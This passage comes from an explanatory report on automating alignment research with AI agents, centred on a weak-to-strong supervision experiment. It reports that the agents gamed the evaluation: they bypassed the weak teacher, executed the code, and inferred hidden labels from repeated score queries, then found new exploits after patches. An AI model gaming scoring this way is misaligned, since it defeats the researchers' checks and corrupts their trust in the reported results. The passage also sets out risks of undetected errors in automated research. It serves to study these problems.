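If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

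Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Anthropic agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, sharing their findings in a forum, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did best when the researchers assigned each one a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

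The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they also changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the hidden labels. The researchers patched some of these exploits, and the agents found new ones. This is the same kind of reward hacking seen in the Atari experiments, but it occurred in research meant to help with alignment.

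The experiment supports Assumption 2 for research with a measurable outcome. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. They concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing good tests. Anthropic extended the approach in August 2026 by having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy.

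Much alignment research has no score by which to judge its results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating this research will produce systematic errors that nobody detects. Training pushes an agent's mistakes toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and the mistakes may not resemble human ones. Some arguments may be beyond people's ability to evaluate. Models that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second scientist's. Even if each result is correct, people could combine them into an overconfident safety assessment.

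Leike argues that people will still be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their own field. For tasks that depend on taste, he suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results, and having them replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication catches chance results but not an error that every copy of the model makes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that the agents' ideas were still understandable, but expect them to become less so if developers reward only results. They suggest also training the agents to keep their work legible.
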